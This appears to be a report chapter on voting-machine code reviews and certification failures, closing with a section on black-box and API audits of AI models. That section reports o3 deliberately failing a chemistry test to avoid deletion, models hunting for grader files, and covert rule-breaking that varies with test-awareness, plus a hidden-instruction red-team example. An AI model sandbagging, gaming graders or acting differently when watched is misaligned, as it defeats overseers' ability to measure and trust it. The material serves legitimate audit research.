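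The engineers reported 48 technical problems and rated 16 as high severity. Many were on the server, which the MIT group could not examine. One flaw let a voter cancel the registration of another voter's phone. Voatz's website described a "mixnet", a set of relays that shuffles votes so that nobody can trace them to voters, but the engineers found no mixnet in the code. An outside tester could hardly have shown that it was missing, because the app looks the same to a voter either way.

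Edwards and colleagues also found the code clearly written and free of almost all the common security mistakes. For example, the server properly generated the random numbers for its encryption, which voting system vendors and others often fail to do.

Trail of Bits called this a "white-box" assessment, but the engineers did not get everything they asked for:

- They requested the main server's code on 9 January 2020 and received it on 23 January, two days after the review was due to start.
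- They received a server for live tests on the second-to-last scheduled day. Voatz asked them not to attack it in ways that would disrupt other audits using it.
- They never received the code for the portal that election auditors used, or several of the configuration files they requested.
- Three weeks into the review, they discovered that 883 files had disappeared from the main server's code just before delivery. Most held data for setting up databases, but some held passwords or documentation that would have helped them earlier.

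As a result, they found almost all the problems by reading, much as the Sequoia team had. The table compares the three code reviews, using the Sequoia team's rate of 100 lines an hour and assuming everyone read code 40 hours a week.

| Review | Lines of code | Hours for one reading | Hours available | Share they could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia (California) | 800,000 | 8,000 | 1,920 | 24% |
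| Hart and Premier (Ohio) | 690,000 | 6,900 | 2,160 | 31% |
| Voatz | 168,000 | 1,680 | 480 | 29% |

The Voatz engineers tried to inspect all the code anyway. This meant reading almost 3,000 lines each per day, more than three times the Sequoia team's rate. They concluded that the system probably had flaws they had missed.

Some problems were outside the app and the code. *Voatz Security Assessment Volume II of II* (Edwards and Glas, 2020) describes eight meetings with Voatz staff about how the company designed and ran the system. This work took four person-weeks and produced another 31 findings. For example, Voatz kept no log of the commands its administrators gave, and its staff checked voters' identities by hand with little training material.

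Edwards and colleagues reviewed four earlier technical assessments of Voatz and found that none had set out to look for flaws in the server software. The first, in July 2018, apparently involved no source code and reported only four problems, all of low severity. A later one found that the app's protection against malicious software was switched off during West Virginia's 2018 pilot. A fifth report came from the National Cybersecurity Center, a private organisation with no technical security experts on its staff, and mainly covered whether the app met its users' needs. By the end of 2019, Voatz could truthfully have said that five outside organisations had assessed its system, although none had looked for the server flaws that Trail of Bits would find.

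When Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* appeared in March 2020, Voatz had fixed eight of the 48 technical problems and partly fixed another six. West Virginia and one county in Washington dropped the app for the 2020 primaries. Specter and colleagues attribute that decision to their own review, which they did from outside the company.

### Sarasota County's missing votes

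After the November 2006 election in Sarasota County, Florida, reviewers with access to source code tried to explain an unusually high number of undervotes, which are ballots with no recorded choice in a race. About 18,000 people who voted on ES&S touchscreens had no recorded choice in a close race for Congress between Vern Buchanan and Christine Jennings. The undervote rate was more than 13%, between three and ten times the average for other races, and too high to be explained by voters skipping the race on purpose.

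Florida's Department of State commissioned a review of the machine's software the following month. Yasinsac, Wagner and colleagues (2007), who reported their findings in *Software Review and Security Analysis of the ES&S iVotronic*, had better access than any of the teams in California or Ohio. They received the code on the day they signed the contract. Two of the ES&S programmers who knew it best spent a day and a half answering their questions, and the company's hardware engineers helped by phone. The state supplied election records and let team members try machines set up with Sarasota's ballot.

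They also had to answer a narrower question, which was whether the system's software had caused these undervotes, not whether the system was secure. They listed many ways this could have happened and tried to rule out each one, following the program from when the machine started to when it stored the votes. They looked for faults that fit what voters and poll workers had reported. Some voters said that they had chosen a candidate but that the choice was missing from the summary screen. Others had not noticed the race until the summary screen showed that they had skipped it.

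One suspicion came from an academic study of the machines' logs, which found that machines that had recorded an unusual error message, "Invalid Vote PEB", also tended to have more undervotes. The reviewers traced the message through the code and found that some cases came from a bug that did not affect how the machine recorded or counted votes, and others from something poll workers had done. The academic researchers had only the logs, so they could find the correlation but could not look up what produced the message.

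The team concluded unanimously that the software had not caused or contributed to the undervotes. Claiming that something is absent from the code goes further than the Sequoia team did, and it is easier to get wrong because manual reviewers miss many bugs. The reviewers acknowledged that analysing such a complex system came with no guarantees. Their main advantage was that they knew what the fault would have had to do, so they could concentrate on the code able to do it. Rubin (2007), in *The FSU report on the ES&S iVotronic used in Sarasota County*, called the report exceptional, but noted that the team could analyse only the code that was supposed to be on the machines.

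While looking for a cause of the undervotes, the reviewers also found a serious, unrelated flaw that would let an outsider plant a virus, which would spread from machine to machine on removable storage. Gideon (2007) reported in *Statement to the House Subcommittee on Information Policy, Census and National Archives* that NASED had approved three systems with this flaw between 2004 and 2006.

With the software apparently ruled out, the layout of the ballot became a more likely explanation. The race for Congress had only two candidates and shared a screen with the much longer list for governor, so voters could easily overlook it. The findings fitted this explanation, but the reviewers wrote that neither code review nor statistics could prove or disprove it. The ballot could have misled voters even if the program displayed it exactly as designed. Ted Selker, a researcher at MIT, tested the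 explanation more directly by asking people on campus to vote on machines he had set up. In his early results, they missed a two-candidate race 60% of the time when it appeared with a long list of candidates for governor.

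## Why certification passed flawed voting systems

The Diebold, Hart, Sequoia and ES&S systems that outside reviewers broke into had all passed laboratory tests against a federal standard. Barr, Bishop and colleagues (2005) asked in *Toward Clarifying Election Systems Standards* whether the standard or the testing was at fault. Later evidence suggests that both were. It also shows that vendors had a lot of influence over who tested their products, and that approvals stayed in force after the reasons for trusting them no longer held.

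### A standard without a threat model

*Fixing Federal E-Voting Standards*, by Barr, Bishop and Gondree, criticizes the guidelines that the EAC issued in 2005, which mostly overlapped with the earlier versions. The guidelines contained no threat model and no system model, which would describe the equipment, people and procedures that make up an election. Without a threat model, a laboratory can check that a safeguard exists but cannot judge whether it is good enough, because nobody has specified what it has to stop.

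One rule banned the capability to send unencrypted and unauthenticated information wirelessly. A vendor could take this to mean that a machine may contain a wireless chip as long as the chip stays switched off, or that it may not contain one at all. The first reading is safe only if no dishonest or careless election worker would switch the chip on. The guidelines left unclear whether election workers counted as a threat.

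Other rules required unnecessary protection or only part of the protection needed. Vendors had to keep precinct totals confidential while sending them, although officials publish the same totals on election night. The computer that received the votes had to verify them, but the sender did not have to check who was receiving them. Barr, Bishop and Gondree compare this second rule to a phone call in which Alice gives a secret code word as soon as someone picks up. Mallory could divert the call, learn the code word and later pose as Alice.

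The guidelines also required each machine to pass a "system test" before every election but did not define the term. Some vendors responded with a program that only displayed "System Test Passed" when the machine started. According to Barr, Bishop and Gondree, who do not name the vendors, nobody knew what the test was meant to defeat; they knew only that a machine needed the message to be certified. A laboratory that strictly followed the written requirement had no grounds for failing such a machine.

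Michael Shamos, a computer scientist who had examined more than 100 voting systems, mainly for Pennsylvania and Texas, made a similar complaint about the 2002 standard in his testimony to the House Committee on Science (*Testing and Certification for Voting Equipment*, 2004). The standard required vendors to protect their systems against viruses and document how they did it, but according to Shamos, no laboratory had to test whether the protection worked.

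Carolyn Coggins, who ran voting system tests at the laboratory SysTest, defended the standard at the same hearing. She argued that critics took too narrow a view of security, since rules on accuracy, audit records and even the weight of the paper also protect the vote. She also pointed to a clause that required laboratories to add security tests when someone discovered a new threat. Laboratories therefore cannot fully excuse themselves by saying they tested what the standard listed. But Coggins acknowledged that the clause left much to each laboratory's discretion and was not detailed enough to make their tests consistent.

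### What the laboratories looked for in the code

The laboratories had the source code, so a lack of access does not explain most of what they missed. *Software Testing* (2001), a draft chapter of the 2002 standard, lists questions for the code reviewer, including whether the programmers used indentation and white space consistently, whether variable names reflect their type, and whether the valid range of each variable is defined. Coggins told the House Committee on Science that SysTest also checked that every module had a unique name, one entry and one exit, and an acceptable size.

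Rules about style, such as indentation and naming, make code easier to read and repair, but an attacker looks for data or instructions that a program accepts without checking where they came from. The code that let a county's computer overwrite the software on Hart's machines could have followed every style rule and still been unsafe, because the mistake was in the design.

Some of the rules did concern security. SysTest's reviewers looked for passwords written into the code, and the 2002 standard required controls to stop a program from writing data beyond the space set aside for it. Wagner described how a virus could spread through Diebold's system, starting with that kind of overflow. The testing had failed to enforce a suitable rule. Coggins thought reviewers needed more help, such as a list of dangerous constructions in each programming language, because the security implications are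 hard to spot by reading the code.

Laboratories also failed to enforce a ban on interpreted code, according to John Washburn, a software quality consultant. He testified at a New York hearing published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Certification and Testing of Electronic Voting Systems* (2007). The 1990 and 2002 standards both prohibited interpreted code, meaning instructions that another program translates while the machine is running. Someone who can change those instructions can change what the machine does without touching the approved program. Diebold used interpreted code anyway, and Washburn believed that 11 systems containing it had gone through testing over about four years.

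Laboratories never read some of the code. Mark Skall of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, explained that the rules partly exempted commercial off-the-shelf software because companies such as Microsoft would not hand over their source code. NASED's rules also split the voting software between two laboratories. A hardware laboratory tested the polling-place equipment and its software, while a software laboratory tested the programs for preparing ballots and counting votes centrally. The software laboratory received all the code so that it could run a complete election, but reviewed only part of it. Coggins said that most vendors had to divide their code artificially to fit this arrangement. She wanted one laboratory to be responsible for the whole system.

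### Who chose and paid the laboratories

The vendor picked a laboratory, paid it, and controlled who saw its report. Wagner told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that this gave laboratories a "perverse incentive" to put the vendor's interests above the public's. Shamos had pointed out three years earlier that adding laboratories would not help by itself. A single laboratory has little reason to do a good job, but if there are several, one will get a reputation for being lax and every vendor will want to use it. He proposed giving vendors no part in choosing the laboratory.

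Testing laboratories faced little competition in any case. In 2004 Wyle tested hardware, Ciber tested software, and SysTest had recently been cleared to do both. Staff of the House Committee on Science noted that few other laboratories wanted the work, which looked risky and unlikely to bring in much money. Nobody regularly reviewed the performance of the laboratories that did it.

Outsiders could not judge the laboratories' work either. NASED announced on its website that the laboratories "DO NOT and WILL NOT respond to outside inquiries" about testing. The public could find out that a system had passed, but not how it had passed or how many times it had failed first. Mac Slingerlend, Ciber's chief executive, said that a laboratory and a vendor might go back and forth 50 times before a system met the guidelines. Coggins responded to complaints about secrecy by saying that a state could insist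 on seeing the report before it approved or bought a system. But some states relied on the laboratories so heavily that they dropped their own checks. Pennsylvania, for example, stopped certifying systems in 2002 because it believed the laboratories' testing was enough.

The evidence that payment corrupted the results is weaker than the evidence for the other causes. Donetta Davidson, who chaired the EAC, agreed at the 2007 hearing that there was a conflict of interest, but no witness described a laboratory passing a machine to keep a customer. Vague standards and too few staff could have produced the same careless work. As a remedy, Davidson wanted Congress to give the EAC the power to collect the vendors' fees and assign the laboratories itself, and Slingerlend had no objection. *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007) reports that vendors were still paying the laboratories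 directly when the new federal programme began.

### Ciber and the missing tests

Ciber had tested voting software since 1997. At the 2007 hearing, Representative Carolyn Maloney cited an estimate that Ciber had tested the software in more than 70% of the machines used in November 2006. This work made up about a quarter of 1% of the company's business. One man in Huntsville, Alabama, had been responsible for the testing for about ten years. Slingerlend compared him to "a cook that doesn't have recipes" because he knew the systems and the vendors very well but did not properly document what he did.

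The EAC began to inspect the laboratories in July 2006 and soon found problems at Ciber. It gave SysTest and Wyle interim accreditation but withheld it from Ciber, which barred Ciber from approving new systems in most states. In September a consulting firm hired by New York State criticised Ciber's plan for testing the security of the state's new machines. The plan had no test methods or procedures for most of the requirements. Ciber answered that the plan was only a draft.

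On 1 February 2007 Wilkey (2007), the EAC's executive director, sent Ciber a list of 31 points, a few of which needed no action. Wilkey had earlier chaired the NASED committee in charge of the laboratories. The EAC's assessor complained that many of Ciber's previous answers were "merely open admissions that further work needs to be done". Ciber was to develop methods for testing security and telecommunications, and a full procedure for testing accuracy, all for the 2002 standard, which had been in use for years. The assessor had also asked for a checklist of every requirement. Ciber replied that it had been unaware of many of the requirements and had expected Wyle to cover them.

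Douglas Kellner, co-chair of New York's State Board of Elections, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that ES&S had asked New York to excuse it from a source code requirement in the 2005 guidelines. The company argued that the requirement had not changed since 2002, and that NASED had approved its system under the 2002 standard. Kellner wanted to know how a noncompliant system had won approval. NASED officials told him that Ciber had recommended it without reporting any failure to comply. According to Kellner, Ciber had never tested for that requirement and had not told anyone. He also said that NASED had approved Diebold's ballot scanner although Ciber had tested none of the security requirements.

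Ciber maintained that it had done the tests and failed only to document them. A spokeswoman told Drew that none of the testing had been "incomplete, inaccurate or flawed", and Slingerlend said much the same under oath. He also complained that the EAC kept changing its requirements, saying that Ciber had largely brought itself into compliance with the 2002 standard when the EAC asked it to meet the 2005 guidelines too.

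Poor documentation explains some of the 31 points, such as missing training records and audit schedules, but it does not easily explain why Ciber did not know about many of the requirements and still had to develop a security test. When Maloney asked whether Ciber had checked the ES&S source code against the 2002 standard, Ciber's vice president for contracts said he would have to ask the technical staff. The letter does not prove that any particular machine went untested, since Wyle may have covered some of the gaps. EAC officials told Drew that they had not tried to find out whether Ciber's weaknesses contributed to problems with specific machines.

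The EAC had acted in the summer of 2006, but voters knew none of this when they went to the polls that November. The public found out only when the *New York Times* published Drew's article on 4 January 2007. InternetNews' *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab* quotes a critic who called the EAC "too deferential to the interests of the voting-machine industry".

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) eventually terminated Ciber's application for interim accreditation (EAC, *Interim Accreditation*). Ciber also applied for full accreditation, which required an assessment by NIST. Two assessors spent four days at the company in December 2007 and found 20 failures to meet the requirements. Most concerned documents, but NIST (2008) considered the most critical failure to be the lack of evidence that Ciber could develop and validate test methods. Other laboratories had shown similar weaknesses.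 Ciber needed two rounds of corrections before NIST accredited it in May 2008. In October the EAC accredited Ciber as its fifth laboratory, on terms that allowed EAC staff to observe its testing on site (EAC, *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab*, 2008).

### Approvals that nobody withdrew

Ciber's troubles cast doubt on every system it had already tested. Davidson told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that the EAC could withdraw certification only from systems that had gone through its own programme. The EAC had not carried NASED's approvals over into that programme or cancelled them. It invited vendors to submit their systems again, and by May 2007 Davidson had received five systems. Kellner found that only one application on the EAC's website used the 2005 guidelines, while the rest used the 2002 standard.

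Wagner called the older approvals a political "hot potato". If an investigation found that a system broke the rules, local officials who had already bought it would be in serious trouble. As he understood it, the EAC thought NASED should deal with its own approvals, and NASED said nothing.

The EAC did set up a scheme for reporting faults, but Washburn pointed out that it covered only EAC-certified systems that had been used in a federal election, and at that point there were none. The scheme also excluded faults that officials could blame on procedure. In June 2006, a programming error in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, had made the equipment miscount a primary. Washburn said the new scheme would have excluded this error because the county had not tested the machines well enough beforehand.

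The EAC certified its first voting system on 6 February 2009, after 17 months of testing, according to Route Fifty's *EAC certifies first voting system under voluntary guidelines testing program* (2009). The country therefore held the 2008 presidential election before any system had been certified under the new programme. States could still act on their own, as California had done.

### Would better laboratories have been enough?

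Wagner thought the laboratories could have done better, but he told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that there was a deeper problem. A single overlooked software mistake can make a paperless machine record the wrong votes, with nothing to check them against. A laboratory that approves such a machine is in effect vouching that its software is perfect, and Wagner said that even the most capable experts easily miss flaws.

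Barr, Bishop and Gondree support this with Rice's theorem, which implies that no single checklist or procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it is correct or secure. A proof may still be possible for a particular program, especially a very small one such as Yee's Pvote, but the systems the laboratories tested were far larger.

Others had more confidence in better testing. Slingerlend thought the country should "press on" with electronic voting now that the EAC and NIST were in charge. Shamos wanted to rebuild the testing system from scratch, but he still saw a place for laboratories. He told Drew that about half the systems he had examined for Pennsylvania had significant defects that the laboratories should have caught. In 2004 he had told Congress that in more than 20 years of use, nobody had verified a case of tampering with votes on a paperless electronic machine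 in the United States.

The state reviews support Shamos on many of the flaws, since a competent laboratory with the same code should also have found the ones Blaze's team found so easily. But they also support Wagner, because the Pennsylvania State team was still finding new flaws when it had to stop. Skall, whose division at NIST was writing the new tests, told Congress that nobody can prove that software works correctly or that a hacker has not broken in.

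Better laboratories would have kept many bad machines out of elections, but relying on software alone would still have been unsafe. Wagner therefore wanted both better certification and paper records that voters could check and officials would routinely audit.

### Reforms after 2006

SysTest was one of the first two laboratories that NIST recommended to the EAC under the new accreditation system. In August 2008, NIST wrote to SysTest with specific concerns about how it was testing voting systems. The EAC suspended the laboratory on 31 October, four days before the presidential election, and lifted the suspension the following March. The Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Accredited Test Laboratories* publicly lists each step. Accreditation had not guaranteed good work, but this time NIST and the EAC were checking on the laboratory afterwards.

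Even a well-run laboratory needs good standards to test against. The 2005 guidelines were a modest update because Congress had allowed only nine months to draft them. Skall promised a much more thorough version by July 2007 and expected it to last for many years. The draft of that version included open-ended vulnerability testing, in which experts look for any way to break a system, much as California's teams did. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, told Congress that researchers had found many of the most serious flaws this way, but only after the machines were in use.

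The EAC's Standards Board objected that open-ended tests had no restrictions and were unsuitable for assessing whether a product conforms to a standard. The objection has some force, because a vendor can prepare for a list of requirements but cannot know in advance what a team of hackers will try, and two teams may reach different verdicts on the same machine. Burstein and Hall (2008), in *Public Comment on the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, Version II (First Round)*, replied that the draft did set limits by specifying who should be on the team, what they could use, and how much effort they should make. A system would fail if the team found a flaw that could change the outcome of an election, stop people from voting or having their votes counted, or reveal how they voted. It would also fail if its safeguards and procedures did not deal adequately with significant threats.

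The draft also required software independence, which means that an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable error in the election result. This answered Wagner's point about perfection, because a laboratory no longer has to find every mistake if officials can detect the effects. The drafting committee had agreed on the requirement in December 2006, but the federal guidelines did not include it until version 2.0, in 2021.

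### Georgia's ballot-marking devices

A lawsuit in Georgia let outsiders examine a system that had passed the reformed certification process. In 2020 Georgia began using Dominion's ImageCast X for everyone who votes in person. It is a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints a completed ballot for a separate scanner to count. Voters and campaigners suing the state asked J. Alex Halderman, who co-wrote the Princeton study of Diebold's machine, and Drew Springall of Auburn University to test it.

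In September 2020 the court authorised the tests, under continuous video monitoring. Halderman writes that the two received one ballot-marking device and one scanner, set up as for a real Georgia election, along with the access cards and passwords that let them operate the equipment as poll workers would. He does not mention source code among the things they received. They spent about 12 person-weeks looking for any way in, and found weaknesses in nearly every part of the system that an attacker could reach:

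- **County computer:** Before each election, staff copy a file describing the ballot from a central computer to every device. An attacker who altered this file could install malicious software on all the devices in the county without going near them.
- **USB connection:** A voter could reach behind the printer, plug a small gadget into its cable and install malicious software from the voting booth. A faulty update had left Georgia's machines open to this.
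- **Access cards:** An attacker could forge a technician's card that gave full control of the device, or make a voter's card that allowed unlimited ballots.
- **Logs:** The device came with a text editor, which anyone with access to the machine could use to change its records.

The first of these closely resembles the route Wagner traced through Diebold's equipment in 2007. The new machines print a paper ballot, but the scanner reads only the QR code and ignores the printed names. Malicious software could change only the QR code, which voters cannot read, or both the QR code and the names. If it changed both, even a full hand count would give the wrong result, and only voters who checked their ballots could notice. When Halderman and his students ran a mock election with machines that changed one vote on every ballot, about 6% of voters reported it.

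The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency responsible for protecting election systems, confirmed the vulnerabilities. On 3 June 2022 it published an advisory listing nine flaws and urged officials to reduce the risks "as soon as possible". Dominion wrote new software, which the EAC certified in March 2023. Halderman and Springall had no access to it, so they could not check whether the repairs worked. Georgia's secretary of state announced that the state would not install the software until after the 2024 presidential election.

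Dominion had meanwhile hired MITRE, a non-profit research company, to assess the study. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) calls the attacks "operationally infeasible". MITRE had no access to the equipment. It assumed the attacks would work as described and assessed whether anyone could carry them out in a real election. It judged that five of the six attacks it considered could affect only one device at a time, and too few votes to matter. The sixth, through the county's computer, could spread widely, but MITRE thought access controls would prevent it. It added that an audit comparing the printed names with the results could detect changes to the QR codes.

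Sequoia had raised much the same objection in 2007, and it is a fair one to raise about any laboratory attack. But MITRE's answer assumes, as it says in a footnote, that officials strictly and effectively control access to Dominion's hardware and software. In early 2021, insiders in at least one Georgia county gave outsiders access to the equipment over several weeks, and the outsiders copied the software and distributed it widely. The audit would not have been much protection either. According to the study, Georgia had to audit only one contest every two years, and an audit cannot detect an attack that also changes the names. Halderman was working for the people suing the state and MITRE for the vendor, but CISA, which had no stake in the lawsuit, confirmed the flaws. Neither Halderman nor MITRE knew of any evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election.

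Federally accredited laboratories had repeatedly tested the ImageCast X, and the EAC and several states had certified it. According to Halderman, the EAC stated that none of the flaws, including the one that could be used to infect a whole county's machines, violated the applicable certification requirements. If so, a laboratory could have carried out every required test and still passed the machine. In 2023 Halderman was still calling for federal certification to include the kind of testing NIST's committee had proposed in 2007, and Senators Warner and Collins had introduced a bill to require it.

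## Black-box and API audits of AI models

The laboratories that approved voting machines could read the source code, but outside auditors of AI models rarely get comparable access. According to Charnock and colleagues, these auditors can often only send a model questions and study the answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare this to doing biology without a microscope, though they grant that black-box audits have had promising results in finding risks.

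### A black-box audit, step by step

Suppose a company says its coding assistant never deletes a user's files without permission, and an auditor who can only use the product wants to check the claim.

The auditor first needs a claim precise enough for a test to prove it false. If the claim mentions permission, it should say whether a vague request to tidy up a folder counts. It should also specify the version of the assistant and whether the claim still holds when someone is trying to trick the assistant. This last condition is a threat model, which the federal voting guidelines lacked.

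Then the auditor writes the test inputs. Some should be ordinary tasks, because only a fair sample of normal use can show how often the assistant fails. Tlaie and Farrell describe two other kinds of test that need only black-box access. One uses material unlike what the model usually handles, such as a project with all its file names in Thai. The other is red-teaming, which uses inputs designed to get past the safeguards, such as a document containing a hidden instruction to delete everything. A few tasks should include a deletion that the assistant is supposed to make, because otherwise an assistant that could not delete anything would get a perfect score.

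Each test should start in a fresh conversation on a disposable computer. The auditor records the full exchange, the date and the version, since a company can change the model behind a product without announcing it. Each task needs more than one run because the software picks tokens partly at random. If the assistant fails a task one time in 20, a single run has a 5% chance of showing the failure, while 50 runs have a 92% chance of showing it at least once. Companies often limit how many requests a customer can send, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits may leave an auditor with too few results for reliable statistics.

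To grade this test, the auditor only has to check which files are gone. Judging whether an answer was dangerous or dishonest is much harder, and an audit can produce more transcripts than people have time to read, so auditors often have a second model grade them under written rules. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values affect their answers, includes its rules for spotting a model that suspects it is being tested. Under these rules, even a hedged remark such as "this might be a test" counts, and more confident remarks get higher scores.

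Automated graders make mistakes too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to catch models cheating in its tests. It estimated how many cases the monitor missed by checking it against cheating that people had found by hand, and described its results as lower bounds.

### How rare a fault can testing find?

Finally, the auditor must state how uncertain the result is. Suppose a fault appears on a share p of inputs. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The tests therefore find the fault at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

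| Share of inputs with the fault | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 300,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 95% |

An audit of 10,000 random tests would probably miss a fault that appears on one input in 100,000. If the product handled 10 million requests a day, the same fault would appear about 100 times a day.

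An auditor can also use the formula to interpret a clean result. If the true failure rate were 3/n, then n tests would have found a failure about 95% of the time. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can reasonably say that the assistant wrongly deletes files in fewer than about one task in 3,300. No number of random tests can establish the company's claim that it never does so.

These figures are correct only if the test inputs are a fair sample of real use and the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the chance of finding the one-in-100,000 fault with 10,000 tests drops from about 10% to about 5%.

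Auditors can find a rare fault with fewer tests if they focus on the kinds of input they suspect will trigger it. Suppose the fault on one input in 100,000 occurs only in projects with Thai file names, and these make up one project in 1,000. The assistant then fails on one input in 100 within that group. An auditor who suspects the group needs 300 tests there for a 95% chance of finding the fault, instead of 300,000 random tests.

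Auditors need a reason to suspect a particular fault, such as earlier failures, a threat model or the company's own test records. In Ohio, the source code gave reviewers leads that testers without it lacked. An auditor who guesses wrong may do worse than with random tests. Targeted tests also do not show how often ordinary users will meet a fault, so a good audit needs both targeted and random tests.

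Neither kind of audit is likely to find a fault that depends on a secret trigger. Hart's voting system printed ballots with the choices already filled in, but only when someone turned on a hidden setting. A model that misbehaved only when its input contained a particular password would be just as hard to catch from outside.

### What an API can add

An API lets an auditor send thousands of inputs from a script, so tests are easy to repeat. Some APIs also let the auditor adjust the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give much the same answer. Raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often, which makes rare failures easier to find. An auditor who finds a failure this way should repeat the test at the product's normal temperature to see whether users could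 encounter it too.

Token probabilities can replace many of these runs. Suppose a delete command consists of three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 in turn. Multiplying them gives 0.0005, so the assistant would write this command about once in 2,000 attempts. But the figure covers only one exact command, and the assistant could delete the files with many others. Charnock and colleagues also note that outsiders can use token probabilities to work out secrets such as a model's size, which gives companies a reason to withhold them.

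Companies sometimes give auditors a version of the model without its safety training (a "helpful-only" model) or switch off the filters around the model. This helps auditors estimate the most harm the model could do and how much of that harm the safeguards prevent. If the helpful-only version answers 80 out of 100 dangerous questions and the finished product answers two, the safeguards are preventing nearly all of the dangerous answers, and the auditor knows to concentrate on those safeguards.

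Auditors can also look for hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model. If a model fails a set of questions but answers them after being trained on a few examples, this suggests that it already had most of the knowledge. Tlaie and Farrell also recommend comparing a model's safety before and after fine-tuning, because customers who adapt a model may accidentally weaken its safeguards.

A model's written reasoning can show why it gave an answer. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave to OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. According to a hidden note, models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry.

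### Testing voting machines before an election

Election officials have long used a black-box test called a "logic and accuracy" test, in which they feed a machine ballots with known votes before an election and compare its totals with the correct ones. Wallach, who had helped study Diebold's leaked code, suggested a similar test to investigate the missing votes in Sarasota County. He told a Senate committee that investigators could borrow a spare machine, film themselves casting a large number of ballots, and check the results (Wallach, 2007, *Testimony of Dan S. Wallach*). A mismatch in the race for Congress would prove that the software was at fault.

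Such tests are good at finding ordinary errors. If the election office linked Abraham Lincoln's counter to another candidate, a few test ballots would reveal it. Intermittent faults take more test ballots to find. In 2006 ES&S told North Carolina that under certain circumstances its touchscreens failed to show the option to write in a candidate "two to three percent of the time". At a rate of 2%, ten test ballots cast under those circumstances would have had an 18% chance of revealing the fault, and 100 an 87% chance.

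Wallach told the senators that testing could never prove that the software had no relevant bugs, and that the only hope of proving this was to read the source code.

Test ballots are even less useful against software that can detect a test, and California's red team showed that this was possible on Sequoia's machines. A malicious program could count every test ballot correctly, move votes on election day, and then, as Wallach warned, erase itself. More test ballots would not help, because the fault never appears during the test. Parallel testing on election day is a better defence because it gives the program fewer clues that it is being tested.

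### Models that recognise a test

AI models can also often tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The comparison with voting machines is an inference. One important difference is that someone has to write the cheating program for a voting machine and get it installed, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

In much of its later training, a model attempts tasks that a computer scores. The training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so a model can do better by working out how the scoring works. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models under test reasoned about "what the grader wants" and searched for files with names like "grader.py". Anthropic found that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. An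 honest company could therefore unknowingly build a model that behaves differently under test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation probably came from a benchmark or a live product, and the share of "test" answers became the transcript's score. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the company's older ones.

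This method needs only an API, so outside auditors can use it. But it shows only that models can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues did not check whether models notice tests unprompted or act on what they notice. A model could also lie about what it had noticed.

The best evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how the researchers edited o3's written reasoning partway through a task. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary audit would have made this model look better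 behaved than it was.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrasting result from Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being in a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so an auditor cannot apply a correction from the o3 experiment to another model. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

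### Apollo Research's case for deeper access

In May 2026 Apollo Research argued that black-box tests were no longer enough to judge whether a model might deceive people or escape their control. It wanted evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is always present and always affects the results. Reading the model's reasoning would reveal only some of this awareness. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, but the model mentioned it at a rate of only 0.8%.

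Apollo Research therefore asked for the model's full written reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with reduced safeguards. Some companies can suppress a model's internal signs that it is in a test, and Apollo Research wanted outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It thought outside evaluators should get whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company could show that the outsiders didn't need it.

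Apollo Research tests models for AI companies and would benefit from the access it asks for. Its assumption that a model's awareness of being tested always affects the results also goes further than the evidence, given what Knecht and colleagues found. The assumption is still a sensible precaution, because an auditor who sees only outputs usually cannot tell whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test.

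The o3 experiment, however, required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which a company could allow through an API without revealing anything else about the model's internals. It therefore does not show that auditors need the activations. The argument for giving auditors the activations depends on the awareness that models do not put into words.

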